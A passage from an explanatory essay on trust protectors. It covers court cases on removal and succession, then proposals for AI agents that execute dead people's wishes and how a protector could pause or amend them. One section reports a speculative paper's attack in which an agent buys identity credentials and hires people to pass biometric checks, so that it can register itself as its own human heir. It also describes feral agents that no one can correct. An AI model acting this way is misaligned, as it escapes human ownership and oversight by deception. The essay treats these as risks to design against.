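Collas Crill, the firm that represented Bernheim, describes the protectors' behaviour as misconduct. The wording in the passages it quotes from the judgment is more cautious: there was a "good arguable case" that the protectors had failed to understand their role. Being removed from office is therefore different from losing a claim for breach of duty. Before the trial, the protectors had offered to step down if they could choose their successor. After the ruling, they agreed to give up the trust's usual indemnity for protectors and to pay Bernheim's costs.

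Collas Crill advises fiduciaries to resign when bad relations might harm the trust, even if they have done nothing wrong. That is sensible for the protector, but it gives beneficiaries a way to get rid of anyone strict. For example, a 19-year-old who is refused $500,000 for a restaurant might never speak to the protector again. A determined beneficiary can also make sure that the hostility affects how the trust runs. Walkers' *Out with the old and in with the new* (2025) says that Jersey's court will take hostility into account if it has or may have that effect, but will not remove a protector merely because of hostility.

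Billevese did not test that danger, because Bernheim was the only current beneficiary, the trustee agreed with her, and the protectors had a financial conflict. Most trusts have several beneficiaries, who may disagree about the protector. In the K Trust case, 11 of the 14 adult beneficiaries applied for removal, according to Mondaq's *Removal of a protector after loss of trust and confidence*. Beneficiaries in a minority may value a protector for standing up to the others, so a court should not decide by majority alone.

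Mills & Reeve also point out that Bernheim could ask the court to remove the protectors only because their powers were fiduciary. So a settlor who removes a protector's duties may also take away the beneficiaries' way of removing the protector.

### When nobody holds the office

In *Rawcliffe v Steele*, a 1990s Isle of Man case, a trust had no protector because nobody had validly filled the post. The appeal judges held that a court could appoint one, just as it can appoint a trustee. Judge Hegarty reasoned that when a power is fiduciary, the law guides its use whoever holds it, so someone else can take over. As a last resort, the court could use the power itself.

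Hegarty made an exception for powers that clearly depend on the personal qualities of the person the settlor chose. This is awkward for settlors who appoint an old friend because nobody else understands them as well. The more the instrument stresses that friendship, the weaker the case for letting a judge appoint a stranger. Naming successors helps even if none of them serves, because it shows that the settlor expected other people to do the job.

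The trust in the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *In the Matter of H Settlement* (2019) had two original protectors who had to act "jointly as one". In 1997 one of them appointed his own successor without the other and resigned. That successor appointed a Mr P in 2002, and the remaining original protector died in 2011. Chief Justice Hargun declared that Mr P had never been protector, because both original protectors should have made the 1997 appointment. Hargun appointed two lawyers as protectors, with the support of both branches of the family, and gave the trustee power to fill any later vacancy.

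A protector's resignation can cause trouble even when nobody is in dispute. In *ST Ltd v AV* (2021), a Cayman Islands case, a protector resigned with immediate effect in July 2020 and named her successor three months later. The trust instrument gave that power to the person "serving as Protector at the time", but she had already resigned. The trustee needed the protector's written consent to distribute money, so it had to know whether the appointment was valid. Justice Segal of the Grand Court held that a resignation and an appointment could be parts of a single process, and that this delay was just short enough for the appointment to stand. The ruling came almost fifteen months after the resignation, and the trust paid the trustee's costs.

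Incapacity is harder to deal with because a protector with dementia may be unable to resign or appoint anybody. The Cayman instrument covered a protector who was "unable or unwilling to act", and Segal said evidence could establish inability if the protector gave no notice. A drafter can avoid an argument over that evidence by saying who decides, such as two doctors.

The English case *PTNZ v AS* (2020), which also concerned the scope of a protector's veto, began as a dispute over who should succeed a protector. AS was the settlor and protector of four trusts. The trustee planned to restructure them and create new trusts for the children of AS's late brother. It asked an English court to approve the plan, and AS died 16 days later without naming a successor. The instruments let his "executor, administrator or personal representative" appoint one, but AS had lived in Monaco, where heirs take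 over an estate directly, without executors. His widow and three children, as his heirs, appointed a new protector, who promptly said he would replace the trustee. Pizzuti-Davidson (2021), in *Trusts*, recounts that the trustee then had to put its plans on hold while the court decided whether the appointment was valid. The new protector promised not to use his powers in the meantime.

Master Shuman upheld the appointment, reasoning that AS had no ties to England and would not have expected to leave an English executor. Much depended on those three words about executors. Law Journals notes that under these instruments the trustee could act without consent whenever there was no protector, so the veto would have disappeared if the heirs had failed. Instead, the trustee needed the consent of a person chosen by one side of the family.

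A clause that lets the veto lapse, like the one in the 2026 Privy Council case, removes the check just when the family may need it most. It suits a trust whose protector was meant to be only one particular person, such as the settlor, and whose trustee the family trusts. But if a power to amend lapses, the old instructions stay in force, so the trustee of the college trust would still be bound to the closed college.

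Some instruments instead pass the protector's powers to the trustee. Law Journals' *Mazzoleni v Summerhill Trust Company (Isle of Man) Ltd* (2021) describes a trust whose protector resigned in 2017 and whose chosen successor declined the job. The trustee then held the protector's powers over itself, including the power to dismiss trustees and agree their fees. The protector was also entitled to see accounts that the beneficiaries could not demand. The trustee refused to appoint a new protector, saying it was giving the beneficiaries financial information anyway and did not want to worsen a family lawsuit in Italy.

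In July 2021 the Manx appeal court told a trustee to reconsider its decision not to appoint a protector, according to the Sovereign Group's *Manx Appeal Court orders trustee to reconsider decision not to appoint protector*. All the adult beneficiaries had asked for one. The judges saw a profound difference between information that a trustee chooses to give and information that someone has a right to demand. The trustee also had an obvious conflict of interest. But the judges did not order it to appoint a protector, because its power to appoint one was discretionary.

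### Another watcher?

Settlors can reduce these risks when they write the instrument, but each safeguard has a cost.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named successors | Death, resignation and incapacity | Cheap to write, but the successors may die first or refuse |
| Joint protectors | Capture of one person | More fees, slower decisions and possible deadlock |
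| Independence rule | Control by the settlor or a relative | Excludes people who know the family, and cannot ensure independent judgment |
| Removal by beneficiaries | Hostility and neglect | Gives the protector a reason to please whoever has the votes |
| Court supervision | Capture, hostility and absence | Slow and expensive, and someone has to apply |

The Cayman instrument allowed only protectors who were independent of the settlor and neither related nor subordinate to them. That rule would have excluded Pugachev, but such rules exclude only people whose relationship to the settlor is one the drafter thought to list. The Wylys' trustees passed a similar test in the tax code and still did everything the brothers asked.

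Giving the beneficiaries control can also shift power to one part of the family. In a Jersey case about the P and R Trusts, a father retired as protector during a dispute over his choice of a new trustee. The P Trust's instrument had named his eldest son and his daughter as the first joint successors. Mondaq's *When is a trustee or a protector not a trustee* says the adult beneficiaries, without the daughter, appointed the two sons instead. She asked the court to declare her brothers' appointments invalid.

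Protectors can ask a court to approve a decision before they carry it out, which protects them from later complaints. In 2025 a Guernsey protector wanted to replace local trustees with British ones, which would make the trusts liable to British tax. The adult beneficiaries, who lived in England, had asked for the change because they felt a moral duty to pay their share. The court approved it (Edwards and Nel, 2025, *Protector's decision to onshore trusts to pay more taxes*). An application like this makes sense for a decision that large, but would waste money on most amendments to a college clause.

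Gregory Alexander's question about who watches the protector also applies to anyone the settlor appoints to do the watching. Someone who can dismiss the protector at will can probably also tell the protector what to do, as the Wylys' protectors could tell the trustees, so adding a watcher with that power mostly shifts the problem to the watcher. It helps more to separate the power to dismiss the protector from the power to choose a replacement, because the next protector may then be no more obedient. The H Trust lacks this separation in one respect, since its trustee can now fill a vacancy in the office that has power to remove trustees.

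Courts are a better final check, because a judge has no stake in the trust and does not depend on the family for work. But judges can act only on what someone brings them. Mr P had held his title for almost 17 years before Hargun ruled that he had never been protector. Sending the accounts and a copy of every amendment to all the adult beneficiaries would cost little and could help them notice a problem. This would not help if they all benefited from the problem, as the Wyly family did.

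For the college trust, the settlor could name two successor protectors and let a majority of the adult grandchildren and later heirs dismiss a protector. An outside law firm would choose the replacement if no named successor was available. The settlor would pay for the extra drafting, and the firm would probably charge for its help. The settlor should name a second firm or a court as a backup, since the first firm may have closed by the time the family needs it.

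## Could an AI carry out a dead person's instructions?

Every safeguard for a protector depends on finding suitable people, and a family may run out of them long before its trust ends. Some lawyers and designers have suggested using AI instead. As of 2026, people can install software that sends messages and closes accounts when its owner stops replying. So far, lawyers have only proposed an AI that would decide trust matters as the dead settlor would have. An AI that would carry out a will forever, with no one able to correct it, exists only as speculative design.

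### Software that acts when its owner goes quiet

Startups use emails, photos and voice recordings to build simulations of dead people for their relatives to talk to, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. AI agents can also act on their owners' instructions, for example by sending an email or making a payment. OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, gained 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week in January 2026, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*.

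Programmers have written add-ons that keep the AI agent OpenClaw working for an owner who has died. The instructions for one add-on, *Afterself* (skills.sh), tell the agent to expect a message from its owner every 72 hours by default. If none comes, the agent sends a reminder, waits another 24 hours and then asks the owner's chosen contacts whether they have heard from the owner. If any contact replies that the owner is fine, the process stops. If most say they cannot reach the owner, the agent starts carrying out the owner's stored plans, which can include sending final messages, closing accounts, posting on social media and transferring cryptocurrency.

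The agent goes ahead even if no contact replies before a deadline, which makes this a poor test for death. Someone who takes their closest friends on a long sailing trip with no phone signal could come home to find their accounts closed.

Afterself also has an optional "ghost mode", in which the agent answers messages in the owner's style. Contacts the owner has named can end this by writing "stop". The instructions don't describe a similar way for them to halt account closures or transfers that have already begun, which could do much more damage.

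Hardly anyone seems to use Afterself, since skills.sh showed one installation a week. ClawKit's *Legacy Testimony* advertises a similar add-on that stores passwords, files and cryptocurrency details and carries out final instructions if the user misses a check-in.

*A Post-Mortem Protocol for AI Agents* (2026) describes a more careful design. A designated person confirms the death, the agent delivers messages and keeps essential payments going during a grace period, and then the agent's data is archived or deleted, as the owner chose. The owner's wishes prevail even if the beneficiaries disagree: "The dead cannot be overruled." That rule may do little harm when the job lasts a few months, but a trust for grandchildren can last for decades.

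The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, offers little help after the owner's death. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes a comment from the standard summary of American agency law. The comment says that a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, must be able throughout the relationship to assess the agent's work, give instructions and dismiss the agent.

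In Desai and Riedl's example, a boss tells an assistant to get a document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant may choose a $150 courier over a $75 one, because an agent has authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. A boss who dislikes the bill can set a limit for next time, which a dead owner can't do. Trust law addresses the settlor's death by giving the beneficiaries rights against the trustee, so a trust is a better fit than agency for an AI that has to work for decades.

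### A trustee trained on the settlor

In a May 2025 magazine article, Murphy and David Hirsch, partners at the same American law firm, proposed training an AI to decide trust matters as the settlor would have. It would learn from the settlor's emails, texts, social media posts, journals and answers to hypothetical questions. They call it a settlor-trained AI trustee. Pulitzer's sons, for example, could have asked one whether to sell the *World*.

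Murphy's other example is Beryl Buck, who left a fortune to help the needy in one California county. After her death the fund's value rose sharply, and the trustees considered spending some of it in other counties. A model trained on Buck's papers could have produced an estimate of whether she cared more about the county or about the needy.

Murphy expects more data to make the simulation more accurate. That is probably true for questions that resemble ones the settlor answered in life. But a settlor who thinks of a question such as "What if the college closes?" can put the answer in the trust instrument. The model is most useful for questions the settlor never considered, and nobody can check its answers to those. A trustee can see that a letter of wishes does not mention a closed college, but a model will usually produce an answer anyway, perhaps in the settlor's own tone.

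Under *Grand View*, wishes that a settlor forms after creating the trust are not evidence of a power's purpose, but a model trained on forty years of emails would blend early and late wishes. A settlor who wants the model to count as evidence should keep a copy from the day the trust begins, along with the answers to the hypothetical questions.

American law does not currently let the model itself serve as trustee. Murphy explains that in most states only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, can do so, and that software is not a legal person that can be sued. The lawyers' workaround is to appoint a limited liability company as trustee. The company's operating agreement requires its human manager to follow the AI's directions. Murphy sees the manager as a safeguard against the AI's errors and "hallucinations" (false statements that sound plausible).

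It is hard to see how the manager can both follow directions and guard against bad ones. A manager who must follow every direction provides no safeguard. If the manager may reject only unlawful directions, the job would resemble the Narrow Role from the Bermuda litigation. If the manager may also judge the merits of a direction, the manager would be the real decision-maker. An ordinary company may also fail the states' test for who can be a trustee.

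Murphy and Hirsch also suggest making the AI a protector or trust director while someone else serves as trustee. A company would probably have to hold this office too, but that is easier to arrange because some states let an ordinary company be a trust director.

But an AI that amends the college clause by predicting what the settlor would have said replaces a living protector's judgment with the dead settlor's. A grandchild who thinks the settlor was wrong then has nobody to persuade. Jersey's court criticised a human protector for seeing himself as the guardian of a settlor's wishes, which is the only role this AI would have.

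The easiest version of the proposal to defend is the mildest, in which a human trustee consults the model as a "living letter of wishes" and remains free to disagree with it. Even then, the model could end up controlling the trustee's decisions, because if the trustee departs from its answer, an unhappy beneficiary can quote that answer in court. FFI Practitioner's *The Fifth Inheritance* raises a similar worry about trustees who consult an AI trained on a respected predecessor's decisions. Relying on such a model could also keep the next generation from learning to make decisions for itself.

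Murphy warns that a settlor who keeps too much control through the model could lose the trust's tax advantages or its protection from creditors. For example, a settlor who keeps retraining the model until death might still have a taxable power to change who benefits. The settlor's private emails could also become evidence if anyone disputed the model's decisions.

The two lawyers' firm, McGuireWoods, quotes them as concluding that a settlor apparently can name such a program as a decision-maker, with enough human oversight, but that the more important question may be whether anyone should.

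### Who answers for a bad decision?

Brown argues in *AI and trusteeship* (2025) that under English law AI can help run a trust but cannot be its trustee. Brown was answering Anselmo Reyes and other academics, not Murphy and Hirsch. Reyes had suggested that AI could become an acceptable trustee, cheaper and more consistent than a human, with human "protectors" to assist it.

Brown's case rests partly on the Trustee Act 2000, which lets English trustees delegate some tasks, but only to people or companies that can bear legal responsibility. A trustee may therefore use an AI to keep records or calculate shares, but must make every discretionary decision and answer for any mistake. An AI's investment suggestions do not count as the advice the Act requires trustees to obtain, because a proper adviser needs a licence.

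Brown also argues that trustees' duties require human judgment. In a 1987 case, a man had left his wife 46/80 of his shares in a hotel company. After she died, her heir asked the trustees for those shares. The court refused because they would form a controlling stake worth more than 46/80 of the total value, which would have been unfair to the other beneficiaries. The trustees had to sell the shares on the open market instead. Brown thinks current AI couldn't make a decision like this.

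This part of the argument is much weaker, because the extra value of a controlling stake is a standard point in business valuation that the AI models of 2026 can easily explain. Brown worries that AI's reasoning is opaque, but also notes that English trustees do not have to give beneficiaries their reasons.

The point about responsibility would hold even if AI became a better judge than any trustee, because a court can order a trustee to repay a loss from their own money, and software has none. Legislators could fill this gap without making AI a legal person. Brown mentions Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which moves responsibility for a self-driving car's accidents from the driver to insurers, software developers and manufacturers. A similar law could make the supplier of an AI trustee pay for the AI's mistakes, provided the supplier was still in business when they were discovered.

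Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* examines whether trustees in the United States can meet their duty to invest prudently if they delegate the work to algorithms. In *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, Erskine (2026) worries more about trusts whose drafters have already cut back everyone's duties.

Erskine imagines a trust company holding a family's business and investments. The trust instrument removes the duty of good faith, excuses the trustee for most mistakes and keeps the trust secret from its beneficiaries. An outsider who is not a fiduciary controls the investments and lets an AI platform move the money without reviewing each of its decisions. The AI then makes a harmful mistake. The outsider owes no duty, the trustee is not liable for following directions, the AI is only a tool, and the beneficiaries do not know the trust exists. Erskine says several states would allow all of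 this, and concludes that no one is responsible.

That may go too far. In the 2013 Bermuda information case, the judges read a sweeping exemption narrowly so that a beneficiary could still enforce the trust. But that beneficiary knew the trust existed, unlike Erskine's beneficiaries. A careless human adviser would leave them in the same position, so AI is not the main cause of their problem, but it could make carelessness more likely. People tend to defer to automated systems even when those systems are wrong, and Erskine expects them to do so more when they face no penalty for failing to check.

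### Instructions that nobody can amend

In all these proposals, some human could still step in. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) imagine an agent that no relative, court or company could redirect. It would run on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain so that no single party can alter it or shut it down. Hu and Long present this as speculative design, which makes a possible future concrete enough for people to react to. Visitors to their website can write an "agentic will" and test it in a simulation, but the project never activates one.

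Writing the will is the first of three stages. An AI interviewer asks at length what the agent may say and to whom, what it may spend, how long it should last and what should end it. Participants can revise their answers weeks later. They can also watch a simulation of their agent dealing with a grieving relative, an impostor or a request they did not foresee, which is more testing than most trust instruments get.

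The second stage is proof of death. Anyone who puts down a deposit may claim that the person has died. The will sets how much weight to give to official registries, chosen witnesses and a long run of missed check-ins. Other people then have time to challenge the claim, but they get less time when the evidence is stronger. Any authenticated sign of life from the person cancels the process, and the claimant loses the deposit.

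In the third stage, the will can no longer be changed, and its money passes to the agent instead of an heir. The agent carries out the will, pays for its own computing, hires other agents when it needs help, and can switch to newer AI models. It may spend only the income from its fund. If that runs low, the agent cuts back and eventually goes dormant until somebody adds money.

People can shut down the agent only by a method that its owner agreed to in the will, such as the joint signatures of several descendants, a court's confirmation or a community vote. The rule doesn't provide a way to change the agent's instructions. If such an agent ran the college trust, the grandchildren might be able to shut it down when the college closed, but they could not tell it to support another college instead.

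The agent would still have to work out what "enrolled at" a closed college means. A newer model might interpret the same words differently, a problem that Hu and Long leave open. Making the text unchangeable therefore moves the power to adapt the instructions from a protector or a judge to whichever model the agent is using at the time.

Hu and Long leave open whether anyone should want an AI to carry out a dead person's instructions. They point out that trustees, courts and disobedient friends have long adapted such instructions to the needs of the living. Franz Kafka asked Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and *The Trial* survives because Brod refused, which they say a faithful agent would not have done.

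The project is still collecting wills, and Hu and Long report four early observations. They do not say how many people took part, so these are examples, not findings about whole religions:

- One participant wanted the agent to look after their social media photos forever and retouch any bad ones.
- A participant from a Chinese tradition of ancestor veneration wanted the agent to bless the grandchildren every year at Qingming, the tomb-sweeping festival. The grandchildren could send it cryptocurrency as an offering, and it would spend the money on keeping itself running.
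- For Buddhists, an agent that never stops conflicts with the teaching that one should let go. Some participants got around this by telling it to keep doing good deeds, so that the merit would reach them in later lives.
- Christian participants let the agent speak about them but never as them, and were comfortable with it giving to charity forever. One asked whether its payments to people they had wronged could still count as their own atonement.

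Some of these instructions have no beneficiary in the usual sense. Nobody living gains much from the retouched photos, so nobody has a strong reason to ask a court to stop or improve the work. A protector whose paramount duty is to the beneficiaries would have little to guide their decisions.

### An heir for every agent

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) starts with an agent whose owner dies without making plans for it. On a blockchain, the agent could keep trading as long as it earned enough to pay for its computing. As it changed models and adapted to its markets, its behaviour would drift from the owner's instructions, with nobody to correct it. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral.

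Hu and Fangting answer with a fictional technical standard, dated 20 February 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. When the owner dies, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent becomes common property. The scheme needs a reliable way to prove that the owner is dead and that the heir is human. Hu and Fangting then attack their own design, using language models to help them play both sides.

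In a false death, an attacker forges certificates or bribes witnesses to say that a living person has died, and the system hands that person's agents to a new owner. In a suppressed death, someone who holds a dead owner's digital keys conceals the death and keeps collecting the agents' earnings. In an induced death, someone murders the owner, and the person who stands to receive valuable agents has a motive to do this if the agents transfer automatically when the owner dies.

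Ordinary inheritance creates the same motive, but a court can investigate a suspicious death before anyone gets the money. An automatic transfer leaves less time for that. Afterself already has a small version of this problem in its optional "mortality pool", which, according to skills.sh, takes members' tokens when the software classifies them as gone and shares the tokens among the remaining members.

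*The Unfinished Digital Estate* (Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe, 2026) lists faked and unreported deaths among the fraud risks for national identity systems. It also reports that online services have no standard way to learn that a user has died, and that authorities sometimes revoke a death notice. A revoked notice would be a serious problem if the person's will had already become unchangeable. Hu and Long admit that their system would eventually declare some missing people dead while they were still alive.

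Hu and Fangting respond to these attacks with more independent witnesses, time for an owner who is still alive to object, and delays before any transfer. Each fix makes the system more like the notaries and courts that blockchain's inventors wanted to avoid.

In the final attack, the agent follows every rule. It sets up an empty organisation, buys identity credentials, hires people to pass biometric checks on its behalf and registers an account of its own as a verified human heir. When its owner dies, the agent becomes its own owner through that account, with perfect paperwork but no human behind it.

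The Wylys' trusts also looked independent on paper, but a judge with enough evidence could determine whether they really were. A register that checks only credentials cannot do that. Hu and Fangting find no lasting fix, since a stronger identity check helps only until an agent learns to pass it. Their rule also depends on voluntary compliance, so the developer of a feral agent could leave it out.

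## What would a living person with limited power to amend an AI agent's instructions need?

Nobody seems to have appointed a protector for an AI agent that works for a dead person, so this is mostly a question of design, with little direct evidence. Trust law offers some guidance, as do two newer practices. Companies name an employee to answer for each AI agent, and some blockchain projects elect a council that can stop or change their code. But neither practice involves a dead principal, so any advice for a dead person's agent is inferred from cases that differ in important ways.

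### The college trust, with software making the payments

Suppose a trust company still owns the $10 million but leaves the yearly payments to an AI agent. Each August the agent emails the college's registrar to ask which grandchildren are enrolled and sends each of them $100,000, but then the college closes.

A capable agent would probably notice and stop paying. But a nearby university might take over the college's name and records, and the agent would have to decide whether that was still the same college. Or one of the grandchildren could buy the college's lapsed web address and answer the agent's email himself.

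The protector signs an amendment that replaces the college with "any accredited college". A human trustee who receives it has a duty to read and follow it, but the agent follows only the text loaded into it. If the trust company files the amendment and forgets to update the agent, the agent will keep making payments under the old terms even though the trust has changed. The protector therefore needs to see the exact instructions the agent is using, and someone needs a clear duty to update them promptly.

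### Employees who answer for company agents

Companies use Microsoft's Entra Agent ID to give AI agents identities and permissions. Microsoft separates an agent's "owners", who handle its settings and passwords, from its "sponsors", who decide whether the company still needs it. Owners are optional, but every new agent must have a sponsor. If nobody names one, the person who creates the agent usually becomes its sponsor.

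In Microsoft's system, an AI agent's sponsor can switch it off, delete it in a way that others can reverse, or name new sponsors, but cannot change its settings. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of edits to Microsoft's documentation, shows that "enabling" was removed from the list of sponsors' powers in September 2026. So a sponsor who switches off an agent by mistake must ask an owner or administrator to restart it. The older page contradicted itself about whether sponsors could enable agents, so Microsoft may have corrected the text without changing the software.

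Microsoft pays less attention to what happens when a sponsor leaves. According to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, the role passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, but nobody tells the manager unless the company has set up notifications. The agent keeps running with all its permissions. On another page, Microsoft lists the transfer itself as a task that an administrator adds to the company's procedure for departing staff, along with emails to the manager and any co-sponsors. The two pages are hard to reconcile, but a company that skips the setup risks having a sponsor who doesn't know about the job or no sponsor at all.

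In the Bermuda vacancy case, Mr P held the title of protector for years without validly holding the office. In Microsoft's system, by contrast, a person can hold the office without knowing it. A successor should therefore have to accept the job in writing, and the old protector should keep access until then if able to stay on.

Microsoft also lets companies make a group the sponsor, which gives every member the sponsor's rights. This helps with succession, but members of a large group may each assume that somebody else is watching. A company always has an administrator who can appoint a new sponsor, but a dead principal has no equivalent unless the trust instrument provides one, such as a law firm or a court.

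### Councils that can stop or change the code

Arbitrum runs networks that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its tokens vote on changes to the code through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an online body whose software carries out many of its decisions. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* also allows a Security Council of twelve elected members to change the code if nine of them agree.

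In a security emergency, the council can act immediately but must publish a report afterwards. Its routine changes take effect only after waiting periods, so that users who object have time to withdraw their money. Token holders elect half the council each year. The constitution advises them not to elect more than three people connected with any one organisation, since four could block every decision.

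The council used its emergency power in April 2026, after hackers stole cryptocurrency from a project called Kelp. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) reports that the council temporarily added a function to a core contract, used it to send a transaction as if it came from the thief's address, and then restored the old code. The transaction froze about 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release the money.

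Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum were grateful. But one pointed out that the council could use the same method to impersonate any address, and others asked it to publish rules for when it would do this again. The constitution limits the council to true emergencies, but nothing in the software enforces that limit. An AI agent's protector could also exceed their authority if they had the administrator's password. Their written powers might cover only replacing a college that has closed, while the password would let them send the whole fund anywhere. Software that accepts changes only to certain fields would enforce the limit.

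The council of ENS, which provides readable names for Ethereum addresses, has a limit of that kind. Five of its eight members can cancel a proposal during the two days between its approval by vote and its execution (ENS, 2026). The council's contract doesn't let it edit the proposal or spend the DAO's money.

Even a power only to cancel can be dangerous. ENS DAO recognised that whoever captured an earlier version of the council could block every proposal, including one to remove the council. It therefore set an expiry date, after which anyone could end the council's power. A proposal on the voting site Tally would have renewed that council with a contract that only a DAO vote could extend, so members could not prolong their own terms.

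That renewal failed because ENS co-founder Nick Johnson, who controlled about half of the voting tokens in use, voted against it, according to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* (2026). He said he supported renewal with different members. Johnson then filed the proposal to give a newly elected council its power, and he now sits on that council. The new members may do the job well, but a five-of-eight rule is a weaker safeguard if one person heavily influences who the eight are. A family has the same problem if the eldest grandchild chooses all the protectors.

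These councils also differ from a protector in having living voters above them. If Arbitrum's token holders dislike the council, they can abolish it.

### Pause, veto, amend or terminate

A settlor can give a protector any combination of four powers over an agent.

| Power | Use in the college trust | Harm from misuse | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop payments while someone checks whether the college has closed | Grandchildren miss a term | The pause ends after 60 days unless a second person extends it |
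| Veto | Refuse one payment based on a suspicious enrolment email | One grandchild loses out repeatedly | Written reasons, which a court can review |
| Amend | Replace the closed college | Money goes to the wrong people for years | Two signatures, advance notice and a list of forbidden changes |
| Terminate | Shut down an unreliable agent | Payments stop with nobody to make them | Find a replacement before the shutdown |

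A company sponsor's powers are mostly to pause or terminate an agent. Those powers suit a company, where an owner can fix a stopped agent's settings. They would not solve the college problem, because the grandchildren need the agent to have new instructions. The 2026 Afterlife Delegation Protocol has the same limitation, because an owner can arrange for others to end the agent but not to amend its instructions.

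A pause should be the easiest power to use, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken payment. Microsoft's rule that an agent must be restarted by someone other than the person who stopped it is sensible for a company, but in a family it would let one hostile protector withhold school fees until the others acted. A reasonable compromise is to have the pause expire after a set time unless a second person extends it. If the agent really is faulty, a second person should be willing to do so.

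The veto works only if the agent has to announce a payment and wait. But a protector who approves the same three routine payments every year for ten years will probably stop reading the requests. It would be better to require approval only for something new, such as a changed bank account or a different kind of proof of enrolment.

Terminating the agent should not end the trust. The agent is more like a bookkeeper than a beneficiary, and the trust company can make three payments a year by hand. This is a strong reason to keep the money with a human or corporate trustee. If the agent itself holds the fund, as in the Afterlife protocol, shutting it down also leaves open who gets the money.

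### What the protector may change, and when

Power to change the conditions for a payment, but not the recipient or the maximum amount, would again suit the college trust. With an AI agent, the protector also needs power to change how the agent checks those conditions. Otherwise, the protector could name a new college but not give the agent its registrar's address, and the agent might be unable to check whether the conditions were met.

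The protector should not be able to amend the limits on their power, the rules for removing a protector or the length of their term. The Wellin protector, Lester Schwartz, made himself harder to remove with an amendment that a court upheld. A drafter can prevent this in one sentence, and the agent's software can reject such a change even if everyone signs it.

The payments depend on more than the written instructions. Hu and Long distinguish an agent's will from its memory and from the AI model that interprets both. If the old model treats the university that absorbed the college as ineligible for payments and its replacement treats it as eligible, switching models has the same effect as amending the instructions.

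The trust company should therefore have to tell the protector before it changes the model. It could run both models on the past ten years of decisions and on a few invented cases, such as a merger, and report any differences. The protector would then approve the change, reject it or first clarify the instructions. The agent's memory needs a similar check, because an agent that has spent years corresponding with one talkative grandchild may have picked up that grandchild's view of what the settlor wanted.

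Deciding what should trigger the power is harder. ENS lists the conditions for cancelling a proposal, including fraud, bought votes and breaches of its constitution, and excludes proposals that are merely unpopular. For the college trust, the list could include the college closing, merging or losing its accreditation. No list will cover everything, so it should end with the general condition that the instruction can no longer achieve its purpose. People will sometimes argue about whether that condition has been met, but that is probably better than having another problem like the closed college.

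A protector also needs to find out when something has gone wrong. The settlor can instruct the agent to ask whenever it is unsure, but it won't ask if it is confident but mistaken. The grandchildren and later heirs should be able to contact the protector directly. Their complaint should be enough to pause the agent, but amending its instructions should require evidence that one of the listed events has happened.

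### Who should hold the power?

For a family trust of this size, three people might be reasonable: a friend of the settlor, a professional and someone whom the adult beneficiaries choose. Any one of them could pause the agent, and any two could amend its instructions. This would cost more than a single protector, and two of the three could still conspire, but one stolen password or one bullied friend would not be enough to redirect the money. No experiment shows that three is the right number. A family with a much smaller fund may be able to afford only one protector and a backup firm.

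Council elections offer a model for choosing a protector's successor. *Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council* (katherine.eth, 2026) describes a vote in which people ranked the candidates and an option called "none below". If a winner cannot serve, the seat passes to the next-ranked candidate, but never to anyone voters ranked below that option. A settlor could similarly rank possible protectors and draw a line under the last acceptable person. If everyone above the line had died or refused, a court or law firm would choose the protector.

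Replacing all the protectors at once is risky because the new ones may not know how to use the software. Arbitrum avoids this by electing half its council at a time, and ENS activated its new council shortly before the old one's power expired. A retiring protector could stay on for a month while the successor tests pausing the agent.

Arbitrum now gives Security Council members two-year terms. *Ratification of Security Council Election Process Improvements* (2026) explains that voters and candidates were tired of elections every six months. The proposal also dropped an earlier idea to let sitting members skip the first round of voting, because many voters thought incumbents should still have to win support. A family could review its protectors every five years, although many beneficiaries would probably approve the current ones.

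The protectors also need to know whom they serve. A company sponsor serves an employer, while each ENS council member signs an agreement with the ENS Foundation to follow a public mandate. In a family trust, the protectors should owe fiduciary duties to the beneficiaries and treat the settlor's purposes as a guide. Courts have required much the same of human protectors.

This does not work for an agent that has no beneficiary, such as one that retouches a dead person's photos. For such an agent, a fixed budget and an end date would probably do more good than a fiduciary duty.

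### While everyone waits

An amendment should take effect only after the beneficiaries have had time to object. Two days may be enough for ENS, whose voters and developers can watch proposals on a public blockchain. A grandchild on holiday could miss a two-day notice, so 30 days seems better for a family. The notice should show the old and new wording, the reason for the change and its likely effect on each person's money.

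Thirty days is too long if the college closes in late August and fees elsewhere are due on September 1. The settlor can prepare for this by authorising the agent to pay one term's fees directly to an accredited college while an amendment is pending or in dispute, and to deduct them from whatever the grandchild later receives. If the objecting heir is right, the trust has lost a few terms' fees instead of $300,000.

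A vacancy should not stop ordinary payments. If the last protector dies while the college is still open, the grandchildren have done nothing to justify losing a year's money. The agent can keep making payments that clearly match the instructions, but it should hold any unusual payments and contact the people on the succession list. If nobody accepts within 90 days, the trust company should go to the backup firm or to court.

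A settlor could also make the agent cut back during a long vacancy, as Hu and Long's agent does when money runs short. After a year without a protector, for example, the agent might lose permission to change models or accept new bank details. This would be safer than Microsoft's default, under which an agent keeps all its permissions even though its new sponsor may not know about it.

The family will need good records if anyone later challenges an amendment. Besides the signatures and reasons, the records should include the exact instructions, the model in use and every payment. Arbitrum's emergency reports are a decent example, since they explain what the council did and identify the transactions so others can check them. The agent should not be able to edit its own records, so the trust company or a bank should keep a separate copy.

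### Where an agent is unlike a trustee

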